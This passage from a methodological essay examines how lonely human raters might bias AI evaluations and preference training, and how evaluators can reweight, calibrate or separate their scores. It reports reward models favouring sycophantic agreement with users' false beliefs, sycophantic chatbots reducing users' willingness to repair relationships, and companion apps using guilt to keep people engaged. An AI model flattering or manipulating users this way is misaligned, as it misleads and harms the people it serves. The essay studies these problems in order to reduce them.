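| 5 | 23% | 60% |
| 10 | 8% | 69% |

When β is 1, the AI reproduces the raters' choices. When β is 10, an 8-point difference between the pools grows to about 60 points. Real training is messier because reward models learn from limited data and score thousands of responses, but small differences near 50% still deserve attention.

Shapira and colleagues apply this to sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. Weak training increases agreement if the reward model scores agreeing responses higher on average than correcting ones. Stronger training can increase agreement even if correcting responses score higher on average, because a few agreeing responses with extremely high scores can be enough.

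They also work out that only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can teach the reward model to favour agreement. Whether it does depends on the agreeing response's average log-odds of winning across those pairs, not on how many of them it tends to win. If it wins 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, the log-odds are 0.41 in each of the nine and −4.6 in the tenth. Their average is slightly negative, so the reward model would learn to favour correction.

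To see how common such a bias is, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Generating more responses and keeping the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

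The experiment shows that reward models often score agreeing responses higher, but it does not show which raters cause this. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may find agreeing responses more supportive, or may share the user's mistake. They conjecture that the bias is stronger when the same person writes the prompt and judges the responses. If so, a lonely person who rates replies to their own messages could influence the reward model more than an equally lonely person who rates replies to strangers' messages.

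### Data that link loneliness to choices

No public dataset seems to record both how lonely raters are and which of two AI responses they chose over many comparisons. The closest evidence comes from a few hundred adolescents who each made a single choice.

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 Americans aged 11 to 15 two conversations about a student whose ideas classmates had ignored. In one, the chatbot said that it cared and would always listen. In the other, it was supportive but pointed out that AI doesn't have feelings. Of the 253 adolescents in the main comparison, 67% preferred the first chatbot, 14% preferred the second and 19% liked both equally.

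Those who preferred the warmer chatbot had poorer family relationships, according to their parents, than those who preferred the plainer one. They also scored somewhat higher on a questionnaire about feeling left out and lacking companionship, which is closer to loneliness than to a lack of contact. Their adjusted average was 16.8 on a scale from 8 to 40, compared with 14.0 for those who preferred the plainer chatbot. This result is borderline, since the paper gives the overall p-value as 0.050 in one place and 0.029 in another, and no difference between pairs of groups was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

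Only about 35 adolescents preferred the plainer chatbot, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Even a clear result would be hard to generalise from one pair of conversations. Lonely adolescents might like warmth in general, or they might dislike being told that the chatbot has no feelings. The analysis also left out 27 adolescents who didn't want to talk to either chatbot, even though general goodwill toward AI would have affected how many gave that answer.

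*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) has the most promising data on adults. Its two trials measured loneliness and social networks in 3,534 British adults, then randomly assigned them to one of five versions of a chatbot, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. In the larger trial, participants talked to the chatbot every weekday for four weeks and rated it after each conversation. At first, they rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. They never rated the warmer versions more helpful overall. Preferences from a single session may therefore exaggerate how much people want warmth, whether or not they are lonely.

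The researchers collected the data needed to test whether lonelier people liked the warmer versions more, but the main results don't include that test. Even if they did, it would use ratings rather than choices. In a separate calibration study, 297 people ranked four versions by preference, but the loneliness scales were part of the two main trials, not this study.

A team with both kinds of data could fit the model

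log-odds of choosing A = r_A − r_B + (b + g × L) × (w_A − w_B)

where L is the rater's loneliness in standard deviations from the average, b is the average rater's taste for warmth, and g is how much that taste rises with each standard deviation of loneliness. The team would need people who don't know the raters' loneliness scores to judge how warm each response is. Loneliness has to be multiplied by a difference between the responses, because a rater's loneliness is the same for both. A model that simply added L would test whether lonely raters click on the left-hand response more often.

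### Checks that need only rater IDs

Many developers know which rater made each choice but nothing about the rater's life, so they can't identify a loneliness effect. They can still estimate how large one could be.

The first step is to measure how much raters differ in their taste for warmth, using pairs in which one response is clearly warmer. If each rater has judged 50 such pairs, chance alone will make their individual log-odds vary with a standard deviation of about 0.28. Suppose the observed standard deviation is 0.35. The real differences between raters then have a standard deviation of about

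√(0.35² − 0.28²) ≈ 0.2

Even if loneliness explained all of these differences, raters who were half a standard deviation lonelier than the public would shift the average taste for warmth by at most 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or about 2.5 percentage points in an evenly matched comparison. If loneliness correlated only 0.15 with the taste for warmth, the shift would be about 0.4 percentage points. An evaluator could then decide whether a shift of either size would change any conclusion.

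This limit depends on loneliness varying about as much among the raters as among the public. If nearly all the raters were equally lonely, they would have the same bias, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

A developer can also retrain the reward model without the fifth of raters who most often choose the warmer response. If the new model ranks the AI systems in the same order, the ranking probably doesn't depend on these raters' preference for warmth, whether or not they are lonely. A different ranking wouldn't by itself justify discarding these raters, since some may have good reasons for their choices.

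Timestamps allow another check. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for preferences that drift during a session, or that change for many raters at once, after allowing for changes in the prompts, instructions and AI model. Even without rater IDs, a developer can look for sudden changes. Drift would show that the raters' state affects their preferences, but tiredness or boredom could cause it as easily as a wish for company.

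For future data, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of items so that each rater judges 15 to 20 of them twice, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Repeats would help a developer tell a stable taste for warmth from random clicking. Swapping the left and right responses the second time would also expose raters who always choose the same side.

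If the IDs still link to active accounts, the developer can invite the raters to take a loneliness survey and match their answers to their past choices. This could work for recent choices, but less well for those made a year ago, and it can't show how much a rater wanted company when they made the choice.

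## Choosing a correction

An evaluator who finds that isolated raters score an AI differently from other raters can, for example, change who does the rating, reweight or adjust the scores, calibrate them against known answers, keep each group's scores separate, or replace ratings with measured outcomes. The right choice depends mainly on whether the evaluator wants to know how the AI's users would rate it or how well it performs.

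### What users would say and what is true

In the earlier example, lonely raters estimate that 78% of an AI's answers are correct, others estimate 74%, and the truth is 70%. Suppose 45% of the raters are lonely, but only 20% of the AI's users are. The raw average is

0.45 × 78 + 0.55 × 74 = 75.8%

Poststratification reweights the two groups to match their shares among users:

0.20 × 78 + 0.80 × 74 = 74.8%

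This is a good estimate of what users would say if asked, but it still overstates accuracy by 4.8 points. Both groups overrate the AI, so no weighted average of their ratings, 78 and 74, can equal the actual accuracy of 70.

Calibration instead subtracts each group's known error. If anchor items show that lonely raters overestimate by 8 points and others by 4, their raw estimates of 78% and 74% both become 70%, and the overall estimate no longer depends on the mix of raters.

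| Option | Result in the example | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced pool | 74.8% | A loneliness survey before hiring | Keeps the error both groups share |
| Poststratification | 74.8% | Loneliness data on raters and users | Keeps the shared error |
| Statistical adjustment | 74.8% at best | A loneliness score for each rater | Keeps the shared error, and noisy scores weaken it |
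| Calibration | 70% | Anchor items | Misleads if the anchors differ from the real task |
| Results by group | 78% and 74% | Enough raters in each group | Doesn't show which group is right |
| Separate reward models | Not applicable | Many choices from each group | People move between groups |
| Task outcomes | 70% | A result that someone can check | Often slow and expensive |

### Matching the raters to the users

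If 45% of applicants are lonely, an evaluator who wants 500 raters, 20% of them lonely, would have to screen about 730 people and turn away about 230 lonely ones. Poststratification lets everyone take part but loses some precision. In this case, 500 weighted raters would provide about as much information as 400 equally weighted ones.

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, used poststratification on a large scale. They had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk to pairs of chatbots, 28 in all, and choose between them. Their model gives each chatbot an overall score and an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group, then weights the adjustments by census figures:

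population score = overall score + sum of (group's share of the population × group's adjustment)

The same method could correct for loneliness. Suppose a chatbot scores 0.30 overall, with an adjustment of +0.20 among lonely people and −0.20 among others. Its score would be 0.28 in a population that is 45% lonely and 0.18 in one that is 20% lonely.

Age mattered most in Petrova and colleagues' data. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. An evaluator who reweights by loneliness but ignores age could therefore miss a larger problem.

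The researchers did not measure loneliness, and their census figures don't cover it. To reweight ratings by loneliness, an evaluator would need figures from a national survey or, better, from a short survey of a random sample of the AI's own users. Reweighting would still assume that the lonely people who sign up for rating work resemble the lonely people who use the AI. Some very isolated people may never join a rating platform, and reweighting can't correct for their absence.

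### Adjusting the scores for loneliness

An evaluator can fit a regression of ratings on loneliness and use it to predict the ratings the raters would have given if they were as lonely as the average user. Unlike dividing raters into groups, this doesn't require an arbitrary cut-off.

A noisy loneliness scale makes the adjustment too small. If the scale has a reliability of 0.8, the regression will recover only about 80% of the true slope. If the raters' extra loneliness had raised the average score by 1 point, the adjustment would remove only about 0.8 points.

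Small groups can make the adjustment wildly wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 raters are lonely, and raters' estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error of the gap between the groups is

√(15²/20 + 15²/80) ≈ 3.8 points

so a true gap of 4 points could plausibly appear as 10 or as −2. Partial pooling, which Petrova's team used for their demographic groups, reduces this problem by shrinking uncertain estimates. The fraction of an estimate to keep is

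ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

where V is the squared standard error and τ is the typical size of the true gaps. If τ is 2 points, ω is about 0.22, and an observed gap of 10 points shrinks to 2.2. The evaluator avoids a wild correction but will undercorrect if the gap really is large.

Using AI may also change how lonely people are. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most used AI mainly for productivity. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group (p = 0.03), and that group also reported more in-person interactions. Two weeks after the study, they were still less lonely than the one-day group.

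Suppose a company randomly assigns people to chatbot A or B for a month and then asks for ratings. If A makes its users half a standard deviation lonelier, and each standard deviation of loneliness goes with ratings 2 points higher, adjusting for loneliness at the end would take 1 point off A's score. That adjustment would remove part of A's effect on its users, so the company should instead adjust for loneliness measured before the month began.

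Evaluators can't go back and measure how lonely experienced users were before they used AI. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer. Participants knew whether they had given up AI, however, which could have influenced how they described their loneliness. Longer-term users may also know the AI's failings better, so adjusting for loneliness could remove some of the effect of that knowledge from their ratings. The error would usually be small, since an effect on loneliness of 0.10 standard deviations would change a rating by only 0.2 points at the same slope.

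### Calibrating against known answers

Calibration is the only way of correcting the ratings themselves that removes an error everyone shares, but the anchors have to resemble the real task. Suppose the raters in the example estimate 65.8% for a batch in which 50% of the answers are right, and 85.8% for a batch in which 90% are right. Their error is 15.8 points on the first batch and −4.2 on the second. An evaluator who used only the first batch would correct the real estimate from 75.8% to 60%, which is 10 points too low. Using both batches gives the line

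estimate = 40.8 + 0.5 × true percentage

and an estimate of 75.8% then corresponds to the true 70%. But because the slope is 0.5, converting estimates back into true percentages doubles any random error in them.

The best anchors are items sampled at random from the real task and mixed in with the others so that raters can't recognise them. In the anchor study proposed earlier, raters learn that about half the answers are wrong. Telling them this is useful for comparing groups, but it would make them more suspicious than usual, so the resulting correction would be wrong for ordinary ratings.

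If experts can check a random sample of answers, the evaluator may barely need the ratings. If true accuracy is 70% and experts check 200 answers, the share they find correct has a standard error of about 3.2 points. Adding ratings of thousands of unchecked answers multiplies that error by √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between ratings and correctness. If r is 0.5, the standard error falls only to 2.8 points.

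Answer keys contain mistakes too. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, warn that the "gold standards" used in machine learning are often biased and almost always noisy. If a key marks 5% of the right answers as wrong, a batch that is 70% correct will score 66.5%, and calibration will pull the raters' estimates down to that figure.

A correction can also go out of date. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, notes that raters can become harsher or more lenient over time, so an evaluator should include a few anchors in every batch. If lonely raters are generous only toward warm answers, the evaluator also needs separate corrections for warm and plain answers.

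Some methods called calibration don't use known answers. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) corrects a reward model's predictions for how each rater uses a 0–100 scale. It fits a line from the model's scores to each person's ratings, then shrinks that line toward the average rater's, using the same ω as above. On PRISM, the preference dataset from 75 countries, this reduced the typical prediction error from 25.5 points to 23.3. Fitting each person's line without shrinkage did slightly worse, at 23.7, because some people had given few ratings.

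That method is designed to predict what each rater will say, so if all the raters overrate an AI, the predictions will overrate it too. The rater-severity model that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied to news summaries has the same limitation, because it compares raters with one another. Raj also found that age, education and four other characteristics explained almost none of the differences in how people used the scale. A correction for lonely raters as a group might likewise miss most of the differences between individuals.

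### Keeping groups apart

Reporting results by group is the simplest option and doesn't require deciding whose opinion should count for more. A report might give 78% for lonely raters, 74% for others and 70% for measured accuracy, with an interval around each figure.

Developers can also train a separate reward model for each group. *PAFO* (2026) notes that a model trained on everyone's choices tends to learn the majority's preferences, so its method trains copies of that model further on each minority group's choices. In the invented example of a taste for warmth, where 20% of raters were lonely, a pooled model would score the accurate response higher for everyone, while separate models would preserve the lonely group's preference for the warm one.

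A group-based correction requires knowing who belongs in which group. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that group-based methods typically rely on stable, coherent groups, while people's preferences may be more fluid. This objection applies well to loneliness, since someone near a cut-off could change groups within two weeks. The paper's method instead trains a small set of reward models that together reflect the distribution of raters' judgments, without first sorting people into groups.

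Separate models also need plenty of data. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that its group-aware model did best where raters often disagreed and many people had rated each item. It performed about as well as other leading methods on politeness and toxicity. A developer with only 20 lonely raters would probably gain little from a separate model.

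When somebody starts using the AI, the developer would also have to ask whether they are lonely, or infer it from their messages, to decide whether to give them the "lonely" model. Many people would find that intrusive. Letting users choose a warmer or plainer tone would avoid this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, discusses whether training should aim for average, subgroup, personalised or robust preferences. A tone setting is a modest form of personalisation that keeps factual standards the same for everyone.

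### Measuring outcomes instead

Evaluators can sometimes test an AI's answers directly instead of relying on users' opinions. They can run the program a coding assistant wrote, or have clinicians check whether a recommended dose is safe. Lonely raters can't bias these tests, which don't use their ratings.

Outcomes are harder to measure when the AI is supposed to improve someone's life. Detecting an effect of 0.10 standard deviations, about the size Zhao's team found for loneliness, would take roughly 1,570 people in each of two groups if the evaluator measured them once. Measuring them before and after would reduce this to about 560 per group if the two scores correlated at 0.8. The evaluator would also have to wait weeks or months, by which time the developer may have replaced the model.

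### Whether to correct a wish for warmth

If a rater thinks 78% of answers are correct when only 70% are, correcting that error doesn't disregard anything the rater wants. But a rater who prefers a warmer reply may not be mistaken about anything.

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can have, which helps explain why the two cases differ. Raters can extend the designers' judgments to new cases, provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or have some authority over the AI's behaviour because they represent the public. If raters provide evidence about a fact, an evaluator should correct their errors. If they are supposed to show what users want, "correcting" lonely raters' preferences gives a false picture of those users. If they have authority, the evaluator has no right to overrule them just because they are lonely.

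The case for respecting a wish for warmth is strongest when people have little other support. Some of the LGBTQ+ participants Hobbs and colleagues surveyed valued chatbots that validated their feelings because nobody around them would. One, who had been suicidal, said a chatbot had suggested many ways to seek help. For someone in that position, a cold but equally accurate reply could be worse. Lonely people also use the AI, so developers need to know their preferences too.

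However, a preference can be sincere and still reward responses that harm the person later. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated its responses 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they had been in the right, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Training on these quality ratings would have made the AI worse for many of these people's relationships. But the researchers measured intentions straight after the chat, so they didn't establish whether anyone failed to make up.

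The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues addresses warmth more directly. People whose chatbots sought a relationship were about 6 points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended than people with colder chatbots, and about 6 points more eager to seek AI companionship in future. Yet their emotional and social health was no better. The difference in social health was 0.04 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10.

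This is evidence that people came to want AI more without a matching benefit, but not that it harmed their health. The result is also an average across the general population, so it could hide a benefit to lonely people.

How much people use a chatbot is weak evidence of whether it meets a need or is addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit in which five of six major companion apps used tactics such as guilt when people said goodbye. The tactics increased engagement, so long sessions don't prove that an app meets a need. But the follow-up to the Replika trial showed that companion apps aren't necessarily addictive.

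Two tests would help distinguish between an error, a need and a harmful preference. First, the evaluator can show raters which response contains a mistake and let them choose again. Ideally, some raters would see a warm response that is accurate, to check that they haven't just learned to avoid warmth. Second, researchers can randomly assign lonely people to warm or plain versions of an equally accurate chatbot, then track their loneliness, social contact and decisions for several months.

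| Result | Interpretation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Raters switch once they learn of the mistake | They had misjudged accuracy | Correct the rating |
| They still want warmth, and warm replies help people | A legitimate need | Count the preference |
| They still want warmth, and it makes no difference later | A matter of taste | Let users choose the tone |
| They still want warmth, but it leaves people worse off | A sincere preference with a harmful effect | Don't train toward it, and look for a safer way to meet the need |

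The last row involves some paternalism, because adults are entitled to choose things that are bad for them. But training an AI on that preference would also affect people who never made the choice. A chatbot that isn't rewarded for harmful replies can still be kind. For example, it can acknowledge that someone is hurt and still tell them that they owe their sister an apology.

### Why not exclude lonely raters?

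Removing the lonely raters from the example gives an estimate of 74%, which is still 4 points too high. The evaluator would remove less than a third of the error but lose 45% of the raters and all information about a fifth of the users.

The remaining raters may share the biases that matter most. Cheng and colleagues found that their results barely changed when they adjusted for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI. They conclude that anyone can be susceptible to a sycophantic AI, not only vulnerable people. They didn't test loneliness, but there is little reason to expect sociable raters to be immune to flattery.

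Excluding lonely raters also risks discrimination. Loneliness is associated with depression and can result from disability, so the rule would disproportionately deny paid work to people with these conditions. Applicants who learned of the rule would have a reason to hide their loneliness, which would make the evaluator's survey unreliable.

Coyne argues that it makes little sense to treat raters as legitimate stakeholders and then remove them for disagreeing with each other or the designers. An evaluator can still exclude people for careless work. Petrova's team removed participants who received three warnings for low-effort messages, less than 1.6% of the sample. That rule depends on what people did during the task and applies to lonely and sociable raters alike.

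### A procedure for each type of evaluation

The evaluator should first decide whether a correction is worth making. By the earlier estimates, loneliness would usually shift the average rating by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. If a shift that small couldn't change the decision, the evaluator can report the raters' loneliness and leave the scores unchanged. Otherwise, the correction depends on what the raters are judging.

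| Evaluation | What to ask or measure | Main correction |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Count correct answers, or ask raters for percentages | Calibrate on a random sample of checked answers |
| Empathy | Ask whether people felt understood, separately from whether the advice was good | Weight to the users and report by group |
| AI versus human | Hide the source and collect ratings of both | Calibrate the AI's and the human's scores separately |
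| Preference training | Collect separate choices for accuracy and warmth | Check accuracy against facts, weight warmth to the users, and test later outcomes |

For factual accuracy, reweighting is useful only if the evaluator also wants to know what users believe. A company might want both figures, since a gap between 74.8% and 70% means users are likely to trust the AI slightly too much.

Ratings of felt empathy can't be checked against a correct answer, so the evaluator shouldn't calibrate them or lower the scores given by people who felt understood. High agreement between raters isn't a sign of quality here, because people with different needs may reasonably disagree.

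When an evaluation compares an AI with a human, correcting only one score can increase the bias. Suppose raters overrate the AI by 5.8 points and the human by 4. The uncorrected comparison is biased towards the AI by 1.8 points. Calibrating only the AI's score would bias it towards the human by 4 points.

In preference training, a single question about which response is better mixes accuracy with warmth, and the two can't be separated afterwards without more data. Coyne recommends collecting separate judgments for separate qualities. People do answer the single question more decisively. In Petrova's study, only 10% of answers about the overall winner were ties, compared with 65% for trust, ethics and safety. For questions of taste, developers should also record the proportion of raters who preferred each response. If 52% prefer the warm response, recording only the winner discards the preferences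 of the other 48%.

Safety may need its own test. Petrova and colleagues suggest that people rarely have a reason to judge safety in open-ended chats, and recommend specialised scenarios. An evaluator of a companion chatbot could use a scenario in which the user plans to cancel on their only friend, then check whether the chatbot encourages them to see the friend.

### What to report

A short checklist would let readers judge the correction for themselves:

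- whether the score estimates users' opinions or the AI's performance
- how the evaluator recruited the raters, and how lonely they were compared with the users
- which loneliness questions the raters answered, and whether they answered before using the AI
- the AI version, and its measured performance on the same material where an answer key exists
- the scores before and after correction, with an interval for each
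- the results and number of raters for each group, leaving out groups small enough to identify someone
- where the anchor items came from, and how often experts disagreed with the answer key
- how many raters the evaluator excluded, and why
- whether the evaluator chose the correction before seeing the results
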